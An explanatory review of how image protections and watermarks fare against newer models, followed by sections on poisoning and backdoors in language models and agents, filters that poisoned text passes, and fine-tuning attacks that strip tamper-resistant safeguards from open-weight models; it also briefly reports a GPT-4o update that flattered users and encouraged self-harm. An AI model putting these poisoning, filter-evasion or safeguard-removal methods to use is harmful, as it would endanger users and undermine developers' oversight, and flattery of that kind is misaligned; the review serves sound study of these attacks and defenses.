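An attacker who waits for newer models would not build anything like LightShed. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* tests what such an attacker can do with general models that redraw a picture according to a text instruction. The researchers gave these models protected pictures and asked them to remove the noise. They did not train the models against any particular protection, although they did adjust how strongly the models redrew the pictures. In eight case studies, this attack weakened all six protection schemes they tested, some only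 partly.

Four of the case studies compare several generations of models on the same task:

- UnGANable (2023) protects portraits against face editing. The editor first has to find a code from which its own model can reproduce the face, and the perturbation leads it to a wrong code. The match rate is the share of reproduced faces that a face recognizer accepts as the same person.
- PRC and VINE (both 2025) are watermarks, hidden marks that let a detector recognize a picture later. PRC adds its mark while a model generates the picture, and VINE adds one to an existing picture.
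- SIREN (2025) adds a mark that should reappear in the output of any model fine-tuned on the marked pictures, so that an artist can prove the use of her work.

The attacker wants a high match rate for UnGANable and low detection rates for the other three.

| Model used to remove the noise | Parameters | UnGANable: faces matched | PRC: marks detected | VINE: marks detected | SIREN: marks detected |
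|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.9 billion | 63% | 88% | 99% | 15% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 6.6 billion | 64% | 0% | 72% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2 billion | 78% | 26% | 82% | 0.1% |
| FLUX.1 | 12 billion | 76% | 26% | 88% | 2% |

UnGANable gives the best evidence of what an attacker can gain by waiting for a newer model, because Stable Diffusion 3 came out a year after it. The match rate rose from 63 percent with Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 78 percent with Stable Diffusion 3, and the newer model also did better when the researchers made the perturbation weaker or stronger. But a slight blur, which needs no AI, also reached 63 percent. A basic photo filter therefore already removed most of the protection, and the newer model added about 15 points.

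Even those 15 points are somewhat uncertain, because the researchers tried eight wordings of the instruction and reported the best one. With Stable Diffusion 3, the match rate ranged from 63 to 78 percent across the wordings and averaged 69. Greater capability also stopped helping at some point. When OpenAI's GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, redrew the faces on which Stable Diffusion 3 had failed, the match rate rose only from 77.8 to 78.6 percent.

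In the watermark tests, newer models did not always remove more marks. Stable Diffusion XL erased every PRC mark, while the later Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 left about a quarter of them detectable. Stable Diffusion XL was also the most effective against VINE and, by a small margin, SIREN. One likely reason is that it changed the pictures more. On PSNR, a standard similarity score in decibels where higher means closer to the original, its PRC pictures scored 24.0 and FLUX.1's scored 28.0. But this can't be the full explanation, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 changed the pictures slightly more, scoring 23.3, and left 88 percent of the marks in place.

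The paper concludes that more advanced and larger models are better at removing protections. Its figures support this when Stable Diffusion 1.5 is compared with the later models, but among the later models, neither release date nor size predicts the result very well. GPT-4o helped remove PRC watermarks. After it redrew the 100 pictures whose marks had best survived FLUX.1, the detector found only 6 percent of all the marks. All the GPT-4o editing in the study cost about $73.

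VINE held up best of the four. Its designers placed the mark in the picture's coarse patterns because redrawing mostly replaces fine detail, and the paper recommends this approach for future protections. But the mark was concentrated near the edges, which left it vulnerable to cropping, an operation much older than image models. When the researchers cropped away 0.7 percent of the image and resized the rest, detection fell from 100 to 7 percent.

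Tree-Ring, another watermark in the study, also partly survived. The detector found it in 79 percent of pictures after FLUX.1 processed them and in 68 percent after GPT-4o did. A specialized attack that also cropped the pictures lowered the detection rate to 18 percent, so purpose-built attacks can still be more effective than general models.

The researchers fine-tuned a model on 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist and had a classifier choose among 40 styles for each generated image. The right style was among the classifier's top three guesses for 1.3 percent of images when the perturbation was left in place, 48.2 percent after INSIGHT, an earlier specialized attack, and 74.6 percent after FLUX.1. Even after FLUX.1, it was the first guess for only 4.1 percent. The published comparison has no figure for unprotected paintings, so it is unclear whether some protection remained or the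 classifier was poor at recognizing this style.

A second test used photographs of cats. Participants compared images from models trained on cleaned pictures with images from models trained on pictures that had never been protected. When LightShed had done the cleaning, they found the resulting images less fitting than the never-protected ones in over 85 percent of pairs. When GPT-4o had done it, they found them more fitting in over 80 percent. The GPT-4o result is weaker evidence against Mist than it seems, because Mist had done little damage for an attacker to repair. When nobody removed the perturbation, participants noticed more noise in the images but showed no significant preference on the other five questions, such as how well the image fitted the word "cat". GPT-4o also tends to make a picture look better than the original, which helps someone who wants attractive images but may be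 a problem for someone who wants one painter's brushwork.

The researchers tried the obvious countermeasure, which was to include the denoiser when computing the perturbation, but it failed for both schemes they tested. The protection survived on only 3 of 17 faces with UnGANable, and SIREN's detection rate after the attack was zero. In both cases the computation stopped making progress soon after they added the denoiser. With UnGANable, the procedure cleaned the picture after each step and may have undone much of what the step had achieved. A better procedure might work.

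### Editors that nobody targeted

Zhao and colleagues tested whether protection computed against one image model still works in editing software that runs on another. They computed six kinds of perturbation, including Mist's, against Stable Diffusion 1.5 and tested them on 2,100 editing tasks. The perturbations spoiled edits about as badly in Stable Diffusion 2.0, the next version in the same family. But five editors built on other models, including ChatGPT and Gemini, edited protected pictures about as well as unprotected ones. For those five, the paper gives example pictures rather than scores.

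Failing to fool an image editor is worse for the protector than failing to fool a face recognizer. A perturbation that fails against one recognizer stays in the photo and may still fool another. An image editor, however, produces a new picture, which tends not to contain the perturbation if the editor wasn't fooled. Anyone can then use that copy with any model, including the one the protector targeted.

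Zhao and colleagues turned this effect into a cleaning method. They adapted a version of FLUX.1 using about 2,000 public pictures with ordinary random noise added, without showing it any protected pictures. For AdvPaint, the protection that disrupted edits most, cleaning raised the similarity between edits of protected pictures and edits of the originals from 13.8 to 19.4 decibels. Unprotected pictures put through the same cleaning scored 19.6, so almost none of the protection remained.

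They also tested style mimicry with three artists and perturbations of half the usual strength. A classifier recognized the right genre in 0.7 percent of images imitating Mist-protected art. After cleaning, the figure was 99.3 percent, compared with 99.7 percent for art that had never been protected. JPEG compression alone, which many websites apply automatically, raised the figure from 0.7 to 90.3 percent.

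Switching to a newer surrogate only partly solves the protector's problem. Zhao and colleagues rebuilt three protections using Step1X-Edit, an editor with the newer transformer architecture, as the surrogate. The protections seriously disrupted that editor, but the FLUX.1 cleaner still removed much of their effect. The cleaner is also a transformer, so sharing an architecture with the surrogate was not enough for the perturbation to transfer.

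Protection can even seem to help the editor. In *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) edited protected and unprotected versions of the same pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and measured how well each result matched the editing instruction. With PhotoGuard, a protection for photographs, the protected version matched at least as well as the unprotected one in 54 to 68 percent of ordinary edits, depending on the score and the instruction, and in 68 to 78 percent of edits to a photo's artistic style. For paintings protected with Mist or Glaze, the range was 54 to 57 percent. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model replaces the perturbation as if it were noise, guided by the text instruction.

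The figures for Mist and Glaze are only slightly above half. Matching the instruction is also an incomplete measure of a successful edit, because a model that ignored the original picture and generated a new one from the text would score very well. If a perturbation makes the model preserve less of the original, the score can rise while the person in the photo becomes harder to recognize.

*Copying As Defense* (Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protection designed around this problem in newer editors. These editors build the new picture in small patches, and for each patch the model divides its attention among the text instruction, the new picture and the original, in shares that add up to one. An earlier protection, DeContext, reduced the original's share, which left the model free to follow the text. The new method pushes that share toward one in a few early layers, so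 little attention remains for the instruction and the editor mostly copies its input. On average, 81.4 percent of edits succeeded on unprotected pictures, 43.0 percent with DeContext and 24.0 percent with the new method.

So protectors can still find perturbations that work against current editors, which fits Zhang and colleagues' optimism about each new class of systems. But the new method relies on a particular way of dividing attention, and its designers call protection "a moving target". About a quarter of edits succeed even on the models it was built for.

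### Is imperfect protection worth having?

In its reply to Hönig and colleagues, the Glaze team thanked them for disclosing the attack before publication and confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0. Its objections concern the attack's drawbacks for the imitator and what artists should conclude from it.

The team argues that noisy upscaling replaces many of the picture's pixels with a model's guesses, so an imitator who removes more of the perturbation also removes more of the original style. The results therefore vary by artist. Flat, smooth styles are the most vulnerable, especially those the model can already reproduce well, such as anime and cartoons. Textured art, high-contrast art and faces lose much more quality. The team later added a correction because it had first tested its own version of the attack, and the researchers'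 code produced better images.

The evidence supports part of this objection. Hönig and colleagues also found large differences between artists, and their annotators may have missed a loss of texture that a painter would see at once. But they did not find that familiar styles were easier to imitate. Noisy upscaling had a success rate of 42.2 percent for historical artists and 43.5 percent for contemporary artists who hardly appear in the model's training data. The objection also concerns only this attack, which relies on a model to fill in missing detail. If newer models fill it in more accurately, the imitation will lose less of the style.

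The main disagreement is about whether temporary protection is worth having. The Glaze team interprets the paper to mean that imperfect protection is worse than none. It replies that virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters are useful even though they aren't guaranteed to work forever. It argues that artists suffer harm every day, and a tool that prevents some of it has value even if someone later breaks it. The team thinks most artists understand this and will update their tools and treat their pictures again. It released Glaze 2.1 with added resistance to noisy upscaling and promised a stronger update later.

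The comparison with spam filters fails for pictures that scrapers already have. An artist can treat her pictures again and replace the files on her own website, but a scraper's archived copies will still have the version 1 perturbation. Hönig and colleagues make this point about Glaze 2.1. They had also tested Glaze 2.0 and an updated version of Mist, and neither stopped their attacks.

Still, style mimicry often does its harm within a limited period. An illustrator may lose commissions this year to someone who imitates her recent work, and a perturbation that holds for six months against imitators with little skill could save some of that income. Temporary protection is usually less useful for a photo of someone's face, which can identify them for decades. But the protection has to last those six months, and the attacks on Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth used software that was already available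 when those tools were released.

Hönig and colleagues' warning is narrower than the Glaze team's summary of it. Like Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, they worry that a weak tool may persuade people to publish pictures they would otherwise have held back. An artist who has to show her work online to find customers would post it anyway, so she loses only some time and image quality by using the tool. But the loss can be permanent for an artist who posts because she trusts the tool. Neither side measured how many artists belong to each group. The LightShed researchers take a position between the two. They warn that artists who use the tools are still at risk, and they want to help develop better ones.

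Kang and colleagues built PATINA to let artists check how well a picture is protected before posting it, which existing tools did not allow. They applied six protection methods at nine strengths to 300 artworks and found that the same method and strength protected some works well and others hardly at all. PATINA runs one short trial on a picture, predicts how well each combination of method and strength would protect it, and recommends the weakest one that should be enough. The researchers set a pass mark at the point where human raters judged about half of the imitations to have lost the style or to be too distorted to use. When the perturbations were equally visible, 17.8 percent of artworks fell short of this mark on one common measure of style if all were given the same setting, compared with 3.8 percent with PATINA.

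If the imitator first cleans the pictures with a strong method, few artworks pass under any setting. PATINA can then only warn the artist, who may decide to keep the picture offline. Its predictions also need recalibrating for each new image model, using artworks on which someone has already fine-tuned that model. An artist can therefore learn how well her picture would hold up against today's models, but not against models released after she posts it.

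## Can poisoned data keep its effect on later models?

Fawkes tries to stop models from recognizing a face in a picture, and Glaze tries to stop them from copying an artist's style. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) has the more ambitious aim of making pictures useless for any training, and much later work builds on its method. The protector adds noise to the pictures once, before uploading them, so the defense is fixed from then on.

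### Noise that gives the answer away

An ordinary adversarial perturbation raises a model's error, but Huang and colleagues look for noise that lowers it. Let x be a picture, y its label, δ the noise and f′ a surrogate model with weights θ. The method solves

min over θ of E [ min over δ of L( f′(x + δ), y ) ], subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The inner step adjusts the noise to minimize the surrogate's loss L, and the outer step trains the surrogate on the noisy pictures. The two steps alternate until the surrogate makes almost no mistakes. The limit ε is 8/255, so no color value changes by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

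A protector can keep a model from learning useful features by making the data easier to fit, because training changes a model only to the extent that the model makes errors. Suppose every ship photo carries one faint pattern and every bird photo carries another. A model can label all the photos correctly from the patterns alone. Once its error is near zero, training barely changes it, so it learns little about what ships and birds look like. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the labels in the training data but not elsewhere. New photos don't carry the patterns, so the model does badly on them.

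Huang and colleagues also made a version with different noise for each picture, so the model has no single pattern to match to a label. They suggest it works because pictures on which the model makes almost no error contribute little to training.

The main tests used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten categories, and ResNet-18, a common image network. After training on unaltered photos, the network labeled 94.8 percent of new photos correctly. After training on photos that each had their own added noise, it labeled 19.9 percent correctly, compared with 10 percent for random guessing. In a face-recognition test, the researchers protected 50 of more than 10,500 people. The model recognized those 50 in 16 percent of new pictures and everyone else in 86 percent. But it could still judge fairly well whether two pictures showed the same protected person, because it had learned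 general facial features from everyone else. Large face-recognition systems rely on this kind of comparison.

### The content is still there to learn

People can still see the ship, so the noise, like any invisible perturbation, can fool only models that learn the pattern before, or instead of, the content. A trainer can therefore defeat the noise by making the pattern less useful or the content easier to learn.

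Stopping training early works against crude versions of the noise. When Huang and colleagues gave each category a random pattern, the network learned some real content first and the patterns later, so a trainer could stop after about 15 passes through the data and keep the useful model. Their optimized noise remained effective throughout training.

Other countermeasures worked better against the optimized noise. Data augmentation, which randomly alters pictures during training, raised accuracy to 58.5 percent at best, and adversarial training raised it to 79 percent. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) explains why adversarial training helps. The noise brings the ordinary loss close to zero, but adversarial training perturbs each picture again and pushes the loss back up, so the model has errors to learn from. The paper proposes noise that keeps the loss low even after the perturbation that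 raises it most, which adds a third step to the optimization (min-min-max).

Trainers can also weaken protective noise by fine-tuning a network that has already learned from a large picture collection, which they now usually do instead of starting from random weights. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six earlier kinds of protective noise on networks pretrained on ImageNet. With the noise from *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, a pretrained ResNet-18 reached 74.5 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 15.2 percent for one trained from scratch. The protection gradually returned as the researchers replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, one after another.

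Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) found in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* that the early layers matter most for filtering out the noise. These layers have learned to respond to the edges and textures of natural pictures, and they remove much of the noise if the trainer freezes them (leaves them unchanged during fine-tuning). For one kind of noise, accuracy was 79.3 percent when the first two of the network's four blocks were frozen and 12.4 percent when the last two were.

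The table shows how Huang and colleagues' original noise fared. All the figures are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| How the trainer used the pictures | Accuracy from unprotected pictures | Accuracy from protected pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch (Huang and colleagues) | 94.8% | 19.9% |
| From scratch, best of four augmentations (Huang and colleagues) | – | 58.5% |
| From scratch, adversarial training (Huang and colleagues) | – | 79% |
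| Fine-tuning a pretrained network (Li and colleagues) | 84.1% | 61.8% |
| The same, after heavy JPEG compression (Li and colleagues) | 74.0% | 74.5% |
| Fine-tuning with early layers frozen (Wang, Ni and colleagues) | 90.5% | 64.9% |

Heavy compression removed the whole effect of the noise but lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about ten points. Pretraining alone removed most of the effect, which may be enough for an attacker who can wait. Li and colleagues also found that newer transformer networks resisted the noise better than older designs, and their accuracy stayed above 90 percent with one kind of noise. The tests used networks that are small by current standards, so they show the direction of the trend but not how today's largest image models would do.

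Protectors have answered this too. Li and colleagues designed noise that overrides what a pretrained network has learned. They adjust the noise until the network labels any picture carrying the "bird" noise as "bird", whatever the picture shows. This cut the pretrained network's accuracy to 14.4 percent and also worked well against networks pretrained on other collections. Moderate compression barely weakened the noise, but the heaviest compression raised accuracy to 68.1 percent, close to the 74.0 percent from clean pictures. Li and colleagues point out that such compression visibly damages the pictures, but this may not matter to a trainer who only wants a working classifier.

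Wang, Ni and colleagues computed an existing kind of noise against a known set of pretrained weights. It protected the pictures from a trainer who used those weights, but transferred poorly to other weights. They then proposed a new kind of noise that imitates natural picture content in the network's early layers. So protectors can still find noise that works against current pretrained networks, but it comes too late for pictures that people uploaded in 2021.

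### Which learners does a certificate cover?

In *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) prove a limited version of the guarantee a protector wants, which is that no trainer can learn much from the protected pictures. The protector first trains a surrogate model on these pictures, which gives weights θ̂. She then makes many copies of the surrogate, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each copy's weights, and measures how accurately each copy labels clean test pictures. She computes the guarantee, called a certificate, from a high quantile of these accuracies.

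Suppose a trainer's weights come from the same kind of random cloud, but the center of the cloud has moved by up to a distance η from θ̂. The theorem states that the q-quantile of accuracy in the moved cloud is at most the q̄-quantile in the original one, where

q̄ = Φ( Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ )

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If q is 0.9 and η equals σ, then q̄ is about 0.989. The protector can therefore take the accuracy that 98.9 percent of her noisy copies stay below, and 90 percent of the classifiers in any such moved cloud will stay below it too. Doubling η raises q̄ to 0.9995, so a certificate for a wider region depends on the very best of the noisy copies. In practice, she estimates the quantile from a finite sample and adds a margin for sampling error.

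The certificate covers classifiers that share the surrogate's architecture and whose weights are drawn from a Gaussian distribution centered within η of the surrogate's weights. It holds for each of them with probability at least q. It doesn't depend on the training method, so it would cover even a method invented in 2035 if the resulting weights fell in this region. But it doesn't cover other architectures, and a trainer who starts from different pretrained weights may end up far outside the region. Wang, Xue and colleagues acknowledge that almost all real attackers belong to a broader group that the proof doesn't cover, and they hope to enlarge the certified region.

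Small changes to a spoiled classifier's weights can also make it useful again. The researchers took a network that Huang and colleagues' noise had reduced to about 10 percent accuracy and fine-tuned it on 5 to 10 percent of the clean CIFAR-10 pictures. Its accuracy rose to nearly 80 percent, while its weights barely changed. The researchers' own noise lowers certified accuracy on ImageNet by at most 18.9 percent compared with earlier methods.

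*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) aims for a stronger guarantee by trying to raise the Bayes error, which is the error rate of the best possible classifier. Raising it would affect every learner, present and future. But if people can still tell what the protected pictures show, the true Bayes error must be low. In practice, adding protected pictures to a clean half of the data still lowered a network's accuracy from 91.2 to 69.7 percent. A trainer who notices such a drop can leave the protected pictures out, which may be all the pictures' owner wanted.

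### Poison that teaches the model something

Malicious poisoners also move first, because they can't change a document once crawlers have copied it. But they usually want the model to learn something, often a backdoor, which is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether larger models dilute poisoned data. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models got proportionally more text, as is usual. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

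The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035 percent for the smallest model, a share more than 20 times as large, yet the effect was about the same. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference as long as the number of poisoned examples stayed the same.

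Producing gibberish is an easy behavior to teach a model. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, but further training on clean text slowly weakened one of them.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behavior through the full training process. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens (word pieces) of web text, 0.1 percent of it poison. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that issues commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent run a command of the poisoner's choice. One trigger was an ordinary word in a file path, which a user might type without thinking, and the other was a rare string of symbols.

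| Model size | Attack success, ordinary trigger | Attack success, rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures count a request as a success if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts. The researchers chose this measure because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times. If the attempts are independent, a 92.7 percent success rate over 32 attempts implies an average success rate of at least about 8 percent per attempt.

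The attack also used a lot of poison, about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut that to 2,500, the rare trigger worked on only 1.4 percent of requests, in a single run. So a few hundred poisoned documents may be enough to make a model produce gibberish, but nobody has shown that they are enough to make an agent run hostile commands.

Whether the poison survived clean training depended on how the documents presented the association. Example conversations like those the agent would later work in had a success rate of only 3.2 percent with the ordinary trigger in the largest model. Documents that stated the association as a fact, in ordinary prose, had the 92.7 percent success rate shown in the table. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training overwrites a habit of answering in a certain way but doesn't correct a false belief. The poison did not depend on the format or details of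 the later training, so it is more likely to work on a model the poisoner has never seen.

### Do larger models learn poison faster?

Several studies found that poisoned data can keep its effect on later models, with some exceptions. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) used 100 poisoned examples to make models misjudge texts that contained a chosen phrase. A 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of these mistakes as one with 770 million parameters, and larger models needed less training to reach the same error rate.

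Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Up to 2 percent of the data was poisoned with examples that taught harmful answers, political bias or insecure code. On average, larger models picked up the bad behavior faster, although the evidence was inconclusive for insecure code that appeared only in a certain year. In one family, Gemma 2, larger models probably picked it up more slowly.

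Bowen and colleagues also describe a second experiment from the 2023 paper, which used poison meant to make models worse at their tasks in general. The 11-billion-parameter model resisted this poison better than the two smaller models did. Three model sizes provide only weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the distinction between poison that teaches a model something and poison that must prevent it from learning.

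### Why the two kinds of poison age differently

Nicholas Carlini, who worked on both the face-recognition attacks and the 2025 poisoning study, said in *A Last-Minute Keynote Talk for DLS* that poisoned training data can put a backdoor in a model. He said it can't protect people from face recognition, because the other side can "just wait" or train a better model.

More capable models are mostly better at learning from data. Protective noise works only if the model fails to learn content that is visible in the image, so better learning tends to defeat it. But a backdoor works if the model learns a rare association from a few documents, which better learning can make easier. The poisoner often needs no surrogate model, because the association is in plain text that any good language model can read.

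Protective and malicious poisoning also differ in how much of the poisoned data has to keep working. When Huang and colleagues protected 80 percent of the training pictures, the network still reached 86.9 percent accuracy. A network trained on only the clean 20 percent reached 84.3 percent, so the protected pictures had contributed little, but the trainer had a good model anyway. A single person can still benefit from protection if all of her pictures carry the noise. A malicious poisoner can succeed even after losing most of the poison.

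A third difference is that a backdoor is harder to notice, and moving second helps a trainer only if it knows there is a problem to fix. A company whose model fails to learn from its pictures can see that something is wrong and look for a fix. In Hu and colleagues' tests, however, poisoned models scored within a point of the clean ones on general benchmarks.

These results don't prove that a fixed poison will work on every later model. The largest models trained from scratch in these experiments had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have. A developer may also change the mix of data or add a training stage that weakens the association. But so far, greater capability alone has tended to make this kind of poison more effective, while making protective noise less effective.

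### A filter is also a first move

Developers clean web text before training on it, usually with published rules. Once a rule is fixed and public, poisoners can write text that passes it. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied tools that opponents of AI use against crawlers. One service offers crawlers code with deliberate mistakes. The researchers found defects in 66.5 percent of its samples, yet a public cleaning process for code accepted 93.6 percent of them, close to the 95.0 percent it accepted of real code. The process mainly checks the code's form, not whether it is correct.

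A second kind of tool traps crawlers in endless pages of generated text. At first only 16.4 percent of this text passed the filters, but a trivial change in punctuation raised the share to 91.9 percent. Text from such tools is already in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. However, text may pass the filters without harming a model, and most of this text wasn't designed to plant a particular behavior.

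More sophisticated filters can also fail. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a language model write short answers to ordinary questions while instructed to favor a certain person, country or religion. They removed every answer in which a word list or another model detected the preference. New models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still picked up the preference.

The researchers then tested filters on this data. A language model told exactly how the attack worked flagged at most 5.8 percent of the poisoned answers, although a similar filter without that information had caught every example of a standard backdoor. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on data favoring Ronald Reagan named him as its favorite in 80 percent of answers after the researchers removed a random tenth of the data, 64 percent after they used the filter told about the attack, and 60 percent after another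 model reworded every answer.

The detection rate was low partly because the researchers had already used the same model to discard anything suspicious. But a real poisoner can do this too, with any filter they can test against. The rewording result is stronger evidence, because nobody had selected the answers to survive rewording. The main limit is that most of the datasets consisted entirely of poisoned answers. The effect of this attack depended on the share of poisoned examples, whereas in Souly and colleagues' experiments it depended on their number. An outsider who controls a tiny part of the web would therefore probably achieve little with this attack.

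Filtering is hard when a small number of poisoned documents is enough to affect a model. In Souly and colleagues' main test, 100 documents failed and 250 worked. If a poisoner posts 10,000 such documents, a filter has to catch about 99 percent of them to bring the number down to 100.

The trainer's main advantage is being able to act again. Souly and colleagues point out that the poisoner chooses the documents first, and the trainer can afterwards inspect both the data and the finished model. Poisoned data that passes every filter in 2026 stays unchanged in the archive, where a better detector may find it in 2028. The trainer can then remove it and train a new model. This helps only if someone checks the archive again, and retraining a large model is expensive.

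Hu and colleagues recommend checking what an agent does instead of relying on clean data. The agent has to issue a command before it can do harm, whatever the trigger is, so the company that runs it can block dangerous commands, isolate the agent from important files or ask a person to confirm. The company can also update these checks when it learns of a new attack, unless it has published the model's weights.

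## Can open-weight models be made to resist later fine-tuning?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer run checks around the model or take it back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, learned from outside tests that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and restored the previous version. It can't roll back gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month.

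Filters on a model's inputs and outputs don't help, since whoever runs an open-weight model can switch them off. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) concludes that such models face many possible attacks and have few possible defenses. Any lasting protection has to be in the weights, where the attacker can study and change it. A released model is tamper-resistant if its safeguards survive such changes, and researchers often call the methods that aim for this "model immunization".

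Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned the safeguards out of thousands of open text models, and that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

### Training against a simulated attacker

The usual method has two levels. On the lower level, a simulated attacker starts from the weights θ that the developer plans to release and fine-tunes them on harmful data. On the upper level, the developer adjusts θ so that this fine-tuning fails. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, give the objective of one such method, which in simplified form is:

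minimize over θ: (average over attacks a in A of H( a(θ) )) + λ · B(θ).

Here a(θ) is the weights that attack a produces, H measures how harmful the attacked model is, and B measures how much worse the unattacked model has become at ordinary tasks. The number λ sets how much importance the developer gives to ordinary use. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a third requirement, that honest users can still fine-tune the model for their own purposes.

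A represents the assumed attacker as a set of attacks that the developer simulates, each with its own data and training method. The developer must run these attacks repeatedly while adjusting θ, so they have to be few and short. In Kuo and colleagues' version of the method, each simulated attack lasted only 4 to 16 training steps. But a real attacker can use any attack, so the developer needs H to be low even for the worst one. The simulated attacker plays the same role as the surrogate model does for a protected portrait.

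*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2025) introduced TAR, the method in the formula. TAR first scrambles the model's internal response to dangerous topics. It then simulates fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the weights before the attack until the attacked model still performs badly on those topics. A second version protects the model's refusals instead.

RepNoise trains a language model so that its internal activity on harmful questions resembles random noise at every layer, which should leave little for later fine-tuning to use.

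SEAM tries to make harmful fine-tuning degrade the model's ordinary performance. Let g_h be the gradient of the model's error on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of its error on ordinary ones. A small training step of size η on harmful data changes the ordinary error by about −η (g_h · g_b). SEAM adjusts the weights so that the two gradients point in opposite directions, which makes the product negative, so each step toward harmful answers increases the ordinary error. But this calculation holds only near the released weights, and the gradients may line up differently once the attacker has moved away from them.

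The other methods began with image models. IMMA protects image generators against style mimicry. Fine-tuning easily restores an artist's style that a developer has erased, so IMMA starts from a model with the style already erased and adjusts its weights so that a simulated attacker's fine-tuning has a high error. MIMA does the same for several artists at once. CLAMP also works on classifiers and language models. It shapes the training dynamics so that even long harmful fine-tuning stays "contractive", which roughly means that successive steps keep drawing the weights together instead of moving them toward the new skill.

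CondNum tries to slow harmful learning when an attacker trains a simple classifier on top of a fixed image network. It raises the task's condition number κ, which is the ratio of the error's steepest curvature to its flattest. If the steepest curvature is 1 and the flattest is 1/κ, a step size much above 1 makes training unstable, so each step removes only about 1/κ of the remaining error in the flattest direction. Reducing that error to 1 percent of its starting value takes about 44 steps if κ is 10 and about 4,600 if κ is 1,000.

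### Running the same attack again

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) suggest that developers of tamper-resistant models should make claims as limited as a safe's TL-15 rating, which means that the safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. They tested RepNoise and TAR almost entirely against the kinds of attack that the developers had said the methods could withstand.

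RepNoise's developers reported that their model still refused over 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues repeated the test with the same model, code, data and settings, but shuffled the training examples. They ran each configuration five times. In two configurations, the most harmful of the five runs produced a model almost as harmful as one without the defense. When they removed the shuffling, they reproduced the published result.

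TAR's developers reported resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but changing the random order of the fine-tuning data defeated TAR in some runs. Other small changes, such as a different implementation of the same training procedure, also weakened the defenses.

Average results across fine-tuning runs are misleading for a released model because an attacker can keep trying. If only one run in five succeeds, an attacker who tries ten times has about an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8^10) of succeeding at least once.

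Qi and colleagues say that defenses like these two may still make attacks harder in some cases, and that later versions may do better.

### Departing from the assumed attacker

Qi and colleagues mostly kept to the developers' assumptions. Li and colleagues deliberately departed from them when testing IMMA, MIMA, CLAMP and CondNum, changing one part of the simulated attack at a time. Li's co-author Chris Thomas had also helped develop CLAMP.

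Their measure is the similarity gap ratio, which comes from the IMMA paper:

SGR = 100 × ( U(original) − U(immunized) ) / U(original).

U is how well a model does the unwanted task after the attacker fine-tunes it. For style mimicry, U is the similarity between the model's pictures and reference pictures in the artist's style. If the original model reaches a similarity of 0.60 and the immunized one 0.45, the ratio is 25. A ratio of zero means immunization made no difference, and a negative ratio means the immunized model learned the style better than the original did.

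The real attacker can depart from the simulated one in three ways:

- *Data.* The attacker can use other pictures or captions for the same style, or add faint perturbations that help the immunized model learn. Artists use such perturbations to stop a model from learning, but here the attacker uses them for the opposite purpose.
- *Training.* The attacker can fine-tune differently, for instance with larger steps.
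- *Starting point.* The attacker can first rewrite the weights so that the model gives exactly the same outputs but responds differently to training.

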